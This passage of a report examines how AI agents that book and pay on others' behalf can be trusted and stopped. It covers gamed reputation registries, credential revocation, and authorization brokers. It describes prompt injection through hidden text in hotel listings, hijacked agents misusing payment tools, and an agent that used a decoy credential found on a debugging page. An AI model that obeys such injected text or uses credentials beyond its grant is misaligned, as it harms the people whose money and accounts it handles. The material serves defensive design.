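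Even an accurate record may not predict how an agent will do on its next task. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a proposed registry for agents, one critic objected that an agent with a score of 90 or 100 will not reproduce its earlier result, because its runs vary. The objection is overstated, since a restaurant's rating is useful even though no two dinners are identical. But because runs vary, B should care about how often an agent fails, and needs results from a fair number of similar tasks to estimate that.

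An agent's record may include few similar tasks when the stakes are highest. If C's agent has booked forty rooms at 15 euros a night without a complaint, it scores 41/42, or 0.98. C can then take 900 euros and disappear, which Hu and Rong call "reputation milking". B can make this less profitable by keeping separate records for small and large bookings, but C's agent then has no relevant record for its first large booking.

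### Does a record survive a new model?

The operator of an agent can replace the model behind it and keep the same name, key and record. In Louck and colleagues' shopping experiments, some models were far easier to deceive than others, so the replacement can make the agent easier to deceive.

Hu and Rong recommend reassessing trust in an agent after new model weights, a change of owner or a security incident, and putting the agent on probation after a major update. One way to do this is to count old outcomes for less. If B counts each one as a quarter of an outcome, C's 8 good bookings and 2 bad ones become 2 and 0.5, and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

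The same rule raises the score of an agent with 2 good bookings and 8 bad ones from 0.25 to 0.33. If B discarded old outcomes entirely, both agents would score 0.5. An operator with a bad record would then benefit from announcing an update, and one with a good record would benefit from hiding it. B could discount only the good outcomes, but an operator who had really replaced a faulty model would get no credit for the change until new evidence came in.

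Splitting the record probably makes more sense. Whether C pays refunds and honours its prices depends mostly on the firm, so that history should carry over when C changes its model. Whether its agent obeys hidden text in a hotel listing depends largely on the model and the software around it, so that part of the record should start again. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for an identity that would make this possible by linking the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. B would still need to find out that the model had changed, and today it mostly has to take C's word for that.

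### Directories, badges and scores

Several organisations already run or propose registries for agents. *TessIndex* (2026) lists the Almanac, which lets software look up agents in the Fetch ecosystem, the related marketplace Agentverse, and the HOL Registry, which aims to index agents across many protocols. HCS-14, a companion standard to HOL, gives an agent one identifier that works across systems. These services help B find C's agent and recognise it again. *TessIndex*, which proposes its own registry, argues that none of them holds the complete record that commerce between agents would need.

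Labels in such systems can suggest more than the issuer has checked. In *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, agents in the top tier, "Verified", may take part in financial transactions and work with other organisations. To qualify an agent, its operator must show control of a web domain, have the agent's founding record included in a public log, or use a hybrid route. A fraudster who owns a domain could meet the first of these requirements. The draft also defines a trust score from 0 to 1, which may draw on past behaviour and peers' opinions. The authority that issues the agent's identity vouches for the score, so B has to decide whether to believe that authority.

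Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposal is a closer equivalent to a certifier. Verification companies would inspect an agent and publish risk scores from 0 to 100. They would test its web address for common security flaws and check its payment account against lists of known threats. These checks could catch a careless operator or a known criminal, but they would not show whether C's agent books good hotels. Another Ethereum proposal lets agents endorse one another by name and withdraw the endorsement later. If B refuses to rely on an agent, that refusal overrides other agents' endorsements in B's own decisions.

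### ERC-8004 in use

The registry with the most public evidence is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries. The first gives each agent a number that leads to a description of its services. The second collects feedback from clients. The third lets independent validators check a piece of work, for instance by redoing it, and publish a result from 0 to 100.

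In the original draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it. A later draft kept a signed authorisation, though according to its text this only partly reduces spam, because Sybil attacks remain possible. An agent could authorise its own fake clients, and it could refuse authorisation to a client it intended to cheat. The version that went live on Ethereum in January 2026 dropped this requirement. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operators can post feedback about it, and an owner can get around that restriction by opening a new account.

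For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet operating on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
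| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations, then, do not lead to a working service. The forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* separately counted about 34,000 agents and found that 95 percent had no clients. Registrations have continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, but that total is a poor measure of how many agents do business.

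The feedback is also hard to interpret. Reviewers use the same numerical field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average of whichever records the caller selects. With no limit on who counts, an attacker who wants to move an agent from an average of *m* over *n* reports to a target *τ* can do it with a single report of

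(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and one report of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Capping reports at 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still send several reports of 100. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one such report to pass a threshold of 90. A median would resist extreme values better than an average, but many fake reviewers could still shift it.

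Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. A shared source suggests a single owner but doesn't prove it. An exchange or agent platform may fund accounts for many unrelated customers, so the flagged shares probably include some honest reviewers. Other patterns also suggest coordination. In the largest groups, reviewers moved across many agents and reused the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

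The flagged, possibly fake reviews did not always raise agents' scores. Among Ethereum agents that also had reviews from unflagged accounts, they raised the typical score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by about 9.

Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money because of these scores. Among the agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received only 70 cents, though that is 259 times the cost of a false report. There is strong evidence that anyone can manipulate these scores cheaply and that many accounts behave as if they are doing so. There is much less evidence of serious fraud, perhaps because so little business depends on the scores yet.

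They recommend, among other changes, that each report refer to a real payment or task. This would make lying more expensive but wouldn't prevent it, because C could pay its own fake customers and get the money back, less fees. The remedy works better if reviewers also risk losing some of their own money for a false report.

### Deposits and limits on exposure

A deposit avoids some of these problems because B doesn't need to know C's history, but it has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If C could steal 900 euros, keep the money even if caught, and expect B to prove the theft half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 1,800 euros. One deposit also can't secure ten bookings at once, for the same reason that two grants of 600 euros could overspend A's budget.

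Hu and Rong add that deposits favour rich participants and don't deter an attacker who is willing to lose the money. The penalty also comes too late to prevent a single disastrous act. A deposit has no direct effect on an agent that is following hidden instructions, though it gives the operator a reason to build an agent that better resists them.

Misconduct is easiest to prove when the work is a computation. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, AgentChain's developers described how their system settles disputes. The client deposits the payment, and the worker locks up collateral and submits a result. Anyone can challenge the result within a set period. The two sides then narrow their disagreement, round by round, to a single step of the calculation, which the system checks. This takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. The loser forfeits its deposit.

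Nobody can check a stay in a Lisbon hotel by rerunning it. For work like this, ERC-8183, a March 2026 proposal that Mao and colleagues describe, holds the payment until an evaluator has judged the work. Its proposers pointed to more than $3 million in payments made between agents without such protection, but nobody has audited that figure. B now has to trust the evaluator, which may be another agent it has never met.

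AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, limits what honest buyers can lose to fake sellers without trying to identify the fakes. Each participant sets how much it is willing to risk on each of the others. If A extends 900 euros of trust to B, and B extends 600 to C, A can pay C up to 600 through that path. The payment reserves the amount on both links. Positive or neutral feedback from A releases it, and negative feedback uses it up permanently.

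An attacker can create 10,000 agents that trust one another without limit, but A's money can reach them only through links from honest participants. If those links total 20 euros, honest buyers can have at most 20 euros at risk at any time. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

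The limit holds only if feedback is accurate. If A's agent is deceived about the room and reports a success, the 600 euros become available to C again, and repeated frauds could cost more than the limit. The network also has to start from participants its designers already trust, much as EigenTrust does. An unknown seller can pay a fee to get its first link from one of them, so even honest newcomers pay to join.

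## How can trust be withdrawn quickly enough?

B's reasons for relying on C can stop holding in the middle of a job, however carefully B chose C, and so can A's reasons for relying on B. Suppose that at 17:33 A learns that an attacker has taken over B's agent. A wants to cancel the authority it gave B, but at 17:30 B passed part of that authority to C, and C's agent is now booking the room.

### From one token to a whole company

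What A should withdraw depends on what went wrong. If a single token has leaked, A can cancel that token, but a stolen private key undermines everything the agent signs with it.

| Target | Who can normally order it | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| One token | the server that issued it, often at the holder's request | every service that accepts the token |
| One grant, such as A's to B | whoever made the grant | everyone who checks actions under it, including C's |
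| One agent's key | the issuer of its certificates, at the operator's request | everyone who accepts those certificates |
| Every copy of a faulty version | nobody alone: the vendor can warn, but each operator must act | all the operators and their partners |
| A whole organisation | each partner for itself, or the managers of a federation | every system that accepts the organisation's issuer |

Typically only the issuer of a certificate can revoke it, according to *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016), though a certificate can name another key that may do so. If C is the first to notice that B's agent is behaving strangely, C can stop dealing with B and warn others, but it usually can't revoke B's certificate. In most systems, revoking a certificate also doesn't revoke the key it certifies, so a thief who has copied an agent's key can keep using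 it with any other certificate for that key unless the operator remembers to have them all revoked.

A faulty software version is the hardest thing to recall, because most credentials name an agent's role and not the version it runs. If a vendor warns the hundred firms that run its purchasing program, each firm still has to find its own copies. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), existing revocation mechanisms mostly deal with grants or workflows, not with agents that operators replace, copy or roll back. An operator who restores last week's backup could bring back the faulty version along with its old credentials.

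### Lessons from website certificates

The web has had this problem for decades, because certificate authorities sometimes have to withdraw a website's certificate before it expires. At first they published revocation lists, which are signed lists of withdrawn certificates that browsers could download. These grew long and were often out of date. *zk-X509* (2026) reports that most authorities update them every 24 hours, and some Korean ones only every 72 hours. A certificate holder who supplies the list can choose an older one that has not yet expired and does not include their certificate.

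Browsers then began checking each certificate with its issuer when they encountered it, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). This slowed page loading and revealed to the issuer which sites people visited. If the issuer did not respond, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, so an attacker who could intercept a connection could also block the check. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, closed its OCSP service in 2025. Browser makers now distribute compressed lists of revoked certificates themselves, and the industry is shortening certificate lifetimes so that revocation matters less.

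Agent systems have similar options, with similar costs.

Short-lived credentials need no revocation message because they stop working on their own. But agents must keep renewing them, and if the issuer is down for longer than a credential lasts, every agent that depends on that issuer stops working. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), an expired draft submitted to the IETF, recommends renewing a credential when 50 to 75 percent of its life has passed. It lets operators rely on expiry for routine changes but still requires a way to revoke credentials in an emergency.

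A status list is a compact version of the revocation list. The issuer publishes a signed file with one entry for each credential, and the verifier downloads the file and looks up the credential's entry. The issuer learns less about who is dealing with whom than it would if the verifier asked about each credential separately, but the verifier misses any revocation published since its last download.

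Asking the issuer at each use gives the most current answer, but it adds a network request to every action and makes the issuer a single point of failure. If the verifier checks every grant in a delegation chain separately, the delay can grow with the length of the chain.

With pushed events, the issuer tells verifiers about a withdrawal as soon as it happens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security notices to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular notices, such as "session revoked". ITmedia describes a related profile that Okta and other login companies are developing. If an attacker hijacks an employee's account, services that follow this profile would end the employee's sessions and cancel her tokens, also cutting off any agent acting for her. The main drawback of pushing events is that the sender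 has to know whom to notify.

### Actions before the door closes

The damage an agent can do after a withdrawal depends on how long its credential still works. Let *r* be the token's remaining life, *p* the time between a verifier's status checks, and *d* the time that news of the withdrawal takes to arrive. In the worst case, the verifier checks just before the news becomes available and has to wait for its next check. The longest window is then

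min(*r*, *p* + *d*).

For an agent that takes 5 actions a second with a new ten-minute token, this gives:

| Arrangement | Longest window | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| No status check | 600 seconds | 3,000 |
| New status list every 24 hours | 600 seconds | 3,000 |
| Check every 30 seconds, 5-second delay | 35 seconds | 175 |
| Pushed event, 5-second delay | 5 seconds | 25 |

The daily list is useless here because the ten-minute token expires first. King and colleagues suggest that verifiers refresh their stored status data every few minutes where security matters most, and hourly where the risk is lower. For a ten-minute token, an hourly refresh guarantees no more protection than no check at all. King and colleagues also advise verifiers to tolerate clock differences of about five minutes when checking expiry times, which could keep the token working for fifteen minutes and allow 4,500 actions.

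All four arrangements limit how long an agent can act, so an agent that works twice as fast can do twice as much harm. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of actions instead. A credential might allow 50 actions, after which the agent must ask for a new one. If the issuer has revoked the agent's authority, the agent can take at most what remains of the 50 actions, however fast it works. In a simulation of an agent taking 100 actions per time step, a credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, a pushed revocation allowed 500, and a budget of 50 actions allowed 50.

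These results match the formulas because the simulation follows the same rules, so they confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real networks. The budget's advantage also disappears when agents are slow. In a simulated bank whose ten agents acted about half the time, a budget of 60 allowed 32 unauthorised actions on average, compared with 30 under simple expiry and 15 under pushed revocation. Something other than the agent also has to count the actions, since a compromised agent could ignore its own limit. In *AgentCap* (2026), a gateway checks the remaining budget and the revocation status before each action, although it can verify the token's signature without contacting the issuer.

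No such budget protects A from a single 590-euro charge. A provider can reasonably rely on a 30-second-old status while an agent compares prices, but it should check again before it takes the money. The formula also counts only the time after A orders the withdrawal. If the attacker took over B's agent at 16:00 and A noticed at 17:33, those 93 minutes matter more than whether the order took 5 or 35 seconds to arrive.

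### Delivered but not enforced

The delay *d* is hard to know, because a notice can arrive at a company without reaching the component that has to act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues a signed notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
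5. Every gateway that could allow the agent's actions starts refusing them.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

Liu and colleagues tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent real CAEP notices to two receivers, each of which controlled four gateways. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so Keycloak recorded it as delivered, but the receiver's gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them. This happened in all 30 rounds and again in a repeat on new machines.

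The result shows that A's administrator can't rely on a "delivered" message. It doesn't show that half of revocations fail, because Liu and colleagues chose which gateways to cut off, and they say that the figure is not an incident rate. Switching from pushed notices to polling afterwards would not necessarily help, because the sender removes a notice from its queue once the receiver has acknowledged it.

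They also tried this with a working agent that ran GPT-4.1 mini and could change its plan after each result. With the revocation enforced, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the notice stuck at the receiver, it made 344 further calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. An agent often stops trying after a refusal, so enforcement also affects the number of attempts.

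Most other measurements are even less informative about delays between companies. *Optional Traps* (2026) planted decoy credentials for attacking agents to find and reports that its gateway revoked three of these agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them a decoy. It then refused their 58 later requests. The gateway acted as soon as an agent used a decoy, so the times mostly measure how long the agents took to use one. A single gateway also both detected the misuse and enforced the revocation, whereas A, B and C would have to tell each other.

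The Shared Signals Framework gives organisations a standard format for notifying one another of revocations, so Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* overstates the problem when it argues that connected organisations have no standard way to receive them. The paper cites an incident in which attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product, to access its customers' data. Using the framework would still require A and C to have connected their systems in advance, and A may not know that C is involved. Many firms struggle to stop even their own agents. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling agents' access, cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 60 percent of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

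### The Lisbon booking at 17:33

A now revokes B's grant. What happens to C depends on how C got its authority.

If a separate server issued C's token, A's revocation may have no effect on it. The server checked B's authority at 17:30 and gave C a token that works until 17:40, without keeping any link to A's grant. C's agent can finish the booking unless somebody finds that server and asks it to cancel the token. B knows which server issued the token, but an attacker controls B's agent. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) avoids this problem by issuing the token at every hop, so it can cancel everything below a withdrawn grant. This suits a single firm, but for separate parties to use it, A, B and C would all have to use the same broker.

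If C's token is derived from B's, it contains A's original grant and the limits that B added. A's payment provider can refuse C's charge as soon as it learns that A's grant has ended, without anyone contacting C first. The provider must check the status of every grant in the chain, because C's own part of the token is still valid.

Cancelling everything below B can also go too far. Imagine that another department at A has authorised C's agent through a second travel agency. If A's software treats C as B's subordinate and blocks it entirely, that booking fails too. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result by drawing agents as points and grants as arrows. Let *G* be the whole network, and let reach(*G*) be all the agents that some chain of valid grants connects to a trusted source. Withdrawing grant *e* should stop exactly the agents in

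reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

meaning those that had authority before and have no other source of it now. If A withdraws both agencies' grants together, the software must remove both before recalculating. Considered separately, each withdrawal leaves C with the other source, so a program that merely combined the two answers would never stop C.

Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 runs of 25 workflow and input combinations in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. In all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have stopped an agent that still had another valid source, their method left the agent authorized. A cascade can also stop too few agents if it covers only A's own records and misses C's. The method assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it would need changes for a policy that requires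 two approvals. It also does not address how C learns that authority has been withdrawn.

C may keep its authority from the second agency, but that alone must not allow it to finish the first booking. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would let work continue only if it explicitly switches to another grant that is sufficient by itself. Otherwise, a shared agent could continue withdrawn work under someone else's permission.

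### When the booking is already under way

Suppose C's agent reserved the room at 17:32, and the hotel's system has queued the charge for 17:45. The system may not check C's token again before charging, so the payment could go through even if A's controller shows that the token is revoked, the task is cancelled and the program has stopped. Zhu and Wang use a similar example to show that none of these signals proves the work has ended.

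Under A2A and MCP, A can only request that the task be cancelled. *Airlock* (2026) quotes the July 2026 version of MCP, which says the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". It also finds that, among agent frameworks, CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, while the OpenAI Agents SDK can cancel a run but does not stop certain tools that have already started.

Zhu and Wang propose putting a barrier at the last system that can still prevent the effect, such as the one that takes the payment. The barrier rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn grant, including requests queued before the withdrawal. In their small test suite, a late action went through in all three runs without a barrier and in none of the four with one. If a system can't report whether it has unfinished work, their method records the result as indeterminate rather than as a successful shutdown.

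Once the hotel has taken the money, blocking is too late. Somebody has to cancel the booking, and C's agent may need a valid credential to do that. If A revokes all of C's access to the reservation, C can no longer cancel it. Permission to cancel should therefore last longer than permission to book.

A may also have to pay for a booking that it tried to stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a principal who presented the agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. If the hotel accepted the booking at 17:34 and heard of the revocation at 17:35, A could still owe the hotel the money. Recording the revocation in a public registry might not count as notice to the hotel without legislation to that effect.

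### Checking without a connection

C can verify a Biscuit token without contacting A, so checking the token won't reveal that A has withdrawn it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) concludes that revocation is extremely hard or impossible if the receiver can validate everything by itself. Parakhin reports that the OpenID Foundation considers revocation across chains of tokens that were narrowed offline "largely unsolved".

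One compromise is to require regular proof that an agent still has its authority. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a parent agent signs a "heartbeat", a short statement of the current time period, every ten seconds. Its sub-agents attach a recent heartbeat whenever they log in. The verifier checks the signature with a stored public key and compares the time period with its own clock. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and every sub-agent loses access within about 40 seconds.

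Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but the comparison assumes a one-hour token that nobody checks for revocation. Against a ten-minute token, the improvement would be 15-fold. The verifier can be offline, but sub-agents must stay connected to receive new heartbeats, so a network failure between parent and sub-agent looks the same as a revocation. If a thief copies the parent's heartbeat key, only a message to the verifiers can stop him. The scheme also lets the parent compute its sub-agents' private keys. B might accept this for its own price-comparing helpers, but C would be unwise to use a key that B can reproduce.

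A verifier that relies on a status service must decide what to do when the service is unreachable. If it accepts credentials anyway, as browsers did, an attacker can keep using a revoked token by blocking the service. If it refuses them all, anyone who takes the service offline can stop every agent that depends on it. King and colleagues recommend refusing where security matters most, and accepting with a log entry and a later check where the risk is lower. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) applies this distinction to individual actions. Its design refuses high-consequence actions when it can't get a fresh status, limits how long systems may store an old one, and records which version each decision used. C's agent could still search for rooms during an outage, but it could not charge A's account.

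### False alarms and sabotage

Faster revocation also makes mistakes spread faster. In one *Optional Traps* experiment, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened a debugging page, found the decoy credential, chose it over its own, and lost its access. The gateway followed its rule correctly but cut off an honest agent, because a curious or confused agent can look much like an attacker.

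An attacker could also try to trigger revocations, for example to stop C from doing business during a busy weekend. Signatures prevent the simplest version of this attack. VERA's verifier accepts a revocation only if the firm that made the grant has signed it, and in tests it rejected unauthorised signers. This doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the firm's signing key or tricked its security team into raising a false alarm. A might even abuse its own power to revoke. After finding a cheaper room at 17:34, it could falsely claim that someone had compromised its agent. King and colleagues require a record of when and why a credential was revoked, but A would supply the reason itself.

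They also distinguish revocation, which should be permanent, from suspension, which an administrator can reverse after an investigation. Automatic alarms are safer if they can only suspend one token at a time and a person must approve cutting off a whole company. But a suspended credential still expires on schedule, so if C's ten-minute grant is on hold until 17:41, C loses the booking even if the alarm was false.

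## How much of the need do current frameworks and standards meet?

B's developers can build on existing work if they want all of these protections. Frameworks for building agents already handle messages, tools and sub-agents, and standards exist for most kinds of credential. *Delegation Without Trust*, an August 2026 paper, examines how much of the needed protection these frameworks and standards provide.

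The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent's model writes. It requires that even then, the agent can't exceed the authority it received, stolen credentials can't be used from another machine, and the log shows who authorized each action. Defences that rely on the model to refuse bad requests don't meet this standard, because an attacker who controls the model's output can keep it from refusing.

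### Four attacks and eight requirements

The paper considers four attacks, and all of them could happen in the Lisbon booking:

- Confused deputy: hidden text in a hotel listing leads C's agent to misuse its authority.
- Token theft: someone copies the agent's token and uses it elsewhere.
- Privilege escalation: injected text leads the agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need, such as access to all of A's travel records.
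- Compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over one of B's price-comparing helpers, which holds far more authority than comparing prices requires.

From these attacks the paper derives eight requirements:

1. Software can trace every agent's authority back to a person who granted it.
2. Each grant in a chain can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it.
3. A credential works only for the program that received it.
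4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Programs replace their keys and secrets automatically.
6. A withdrawal promptly reaches every component that checks actions.
7. A log that reveals any tampering links each privileged action to the grants behind it.
8. A component outside the model decides whether to allow each action.

The paper treats the eighth requirement as the crucial one, because a hijacked model that controls access can give itself access. The list doesn't cover how B finds C, whether C is honest, or whether B and C agree on what counts as a hotel. A system could meet all eight requirements and still book the attacker's hotel at 590 euros, because that booking stays within the grant.

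### What the frameworks do by default

The researchers examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorization rules of MCP. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, to test what the framework allowed rather than how easily a model is deceived. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that executes tools, and for MCP the July 2026 specification. The LangGraph result therefore has the most direct evidence.

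By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements and stopped none of the four attacks. MCP did somewhat better because it builds on OAuth. Each token is tied to a specific server, so a thief can't use it at a different one. Tokens can also expire quickly, and the server checks them without involving the client's model. But MCP has no rule for narrowing authority at each step in a chain of agents. If agent A sends a request to agent B, and B then sends one to agent C, MCP also has no way to show C that the request began with A.

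None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add one. The finding applies to the frameworks with nothing added, so it doesn't show how many deployed agents run unprotected. The researchers also wrote a "default runtime", which gave every agent the same powerful bearer token and let the model decide what to allow. All four attacks succeeded against this runtime, but its design gave it almost no way to stop them.

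### Nine standards compared

The paper then rates nine standards against the same requirements. The table shows which of them it credits with fully providing each one, and how it rates MCP in two separate places. (DPoP, in the third row, is a way for a program to prove that it holds the key to which a token is tied.)

| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it | MCP among the frameworks | MCP among the standards |
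|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable authority | token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | partial | partial |
| Narrowing only | macaroons, Biscuit | absent | absent |
| Tied to one program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | partial | partial |
| Quick expiry | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | full | full |
| Key replacement | SPIFFE | partial | absent |
| Prompt withdrawal | none | partial | absent |
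| Tamper-evident log | none | absent | partial |
| Decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | partial | partial |

No single standard meets all eight requirements. By these ratings, SPIFFE and Biscuit together would fully cover six, and adding the other seven standards would still not fully cover the remaining two, withdrawal and logging. Both depend on systems reporting events to each other, which a token format can't enforce.

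The paper also finds no standard profile for issuing a token at each handover that is narrower than the last, tied to the receiving agent, short-lived, and checked outside the model. A profile is a document that specifies how to use several standards together. Without one, B and C could each combine SPIFFE with Biscuit and still be unable to read each other's tokens.

The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and the researchers invite corrections. The ratings for MCP differ between two tables. One covers what MCP provides by default and the other what it can provide, which could explain why logging is absent in the first and partial in the second. It can't explain why key replacement and withdrawal are partial in the first and absent in the second, because a standard can't provide by default something outside its scope. According to the paper's text, OAuth gives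 MCP revocation, so "partial" is probably the better rating for withdrawal. The comparison also omits A2A, AP2 and the Shared Signals Framework. Fixing these problems probably wouldn't change the conclusion that no single standard is enough, but the individual ratings are less reliable.

### A broker between the agents and their tools

To show that the pieces can work together, the researchers built a broker, a program that issues tokens and checks every tool call. It works like this:

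1. Each agent proves its identity with a certificate in the style of SPIFFE.
2. A person logs in, and the broker issues a token for the authority that she grants.
3. When an agent hands over part of its task, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon, and works only for the receiving agent. Only the agent that a token belongs to can ask for this.
4. Before each tool call, the broker checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, whether the right agent is presenting it, and whether the action meets its conditions. It then records the chain of grants in a log.
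5. If someone revokes a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

The broker blocked all four attacks. It also resisted 11 attacks on its design, including guessing its secret key, removing a condition from a token, passing on a token the agent didn't hold, and using a token derived from a revoked one. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 if it held a broad bearer token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4.

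These results show that the broker's code works as designed. They are weaker evidence about real attacks, because the researchers invented the scenarios and wrote both the attacks and the defence. The figure of 1.5 actions is just the average size of the tasks they gave the sub-agents. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on the setup, and they put more weight on the finding that the sub-agent's reach did not grow with the number of actions available. The 200,000 rejected tokens are also unsurprising, since a random token has almost no chance of carrying a valid signature, so that test is mainly useful for finding coding mistakes.

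The researchers have not released the broker's code, which is about 160 lines long, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. They have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tried it with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles. LLM Shield uses different components and relies on customers' existing login systems for revocation, key replacement and tying tokens to programs, so the broker's results don't measure how well LLM Shield works. The 2.6 microseconds covers only the decision. If C had to send a request across the internet to a broker at another firm, sending it would take far longer than the check.

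The broker also depends on the system that identifies agents. In one test, an attacker who presented the victim's identity could use a stolen token. For the Lisbon booking, the larger difficulty is that A, B and C would all have to trust whoever runs the broker, because anyone with its secret key can create any token. If A ran it, C would have to route its tool calls through A's system and accept that A could forge evidence of what A had authorized. If each firm ran its own broker, the brokers would need a way to accept one another's tokens, which the researchers did not build.

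### A refund to the wrong account

The finding about missing checks has some independent support. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. He distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use and deciding whether it may make a particular call. For example, when a developer gives a support agent a refund tool, the framework checks that the tool exists and usually that the account number has the right format, but not whether this customer should receive this refund in this account.

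None of the audited packages made that second check by default. Stripe's toolkit let developers restrict which actions an agent could take and what its access key allowed, but within those limits it forwarded whatever amount and customer the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic examined only the public code, so Stripe's servers may check more.

He demonstrated the gap with a simulated shop. A fixed output, standing in for a hijacked model, asked to change the shop's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain carried out the request. His own checking program, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account was not on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also checks that

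- the operator has listed the tool;
- any payment is below a ceiling;
- the request carries an identifier that prevents the same action from running twice.

It refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate requests.

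An early version of ScopeGate let through payments whose amount was "not a number", a special value in programming. It rejected a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling, but that comparison is always false for "not a number". ScopeGate now requires the amount to be an ordinary number within the permitted range. Short, deterministic checks still need to be inspected, although they are easier to inspect than a language model.

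Choosing a stronger model leads to fewer bad requests, but the check is still needed. In a related benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60 percent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 19 percent. The benchmark uses one researcher's set of attacks, and the results varied widely within both groups. High-volume agents may well run on cheaper models, though he has no data on which models companies use.

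Both audits included LangGraph and reached the same conclusion about it, but each result for the other software comes from a single team. *AgentCap*, a design from November 2026, goes further than a list of approved values. Before issuing permission for a call, it checks where the arguments came from and whether combining this permission with the agent's earlier ones is forbidden. That could stop an agent that has read passport details from sending messages to strangers. But the developer who deploys AgentCap writes its policy, just as ScopeGate's operator writes the approved list. If C installed either system, the system would enforce C's rules. A's limit of 900 euros would apply only if C's software could read A's grant and turn it into a rule of its own.

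### Logins on real servers

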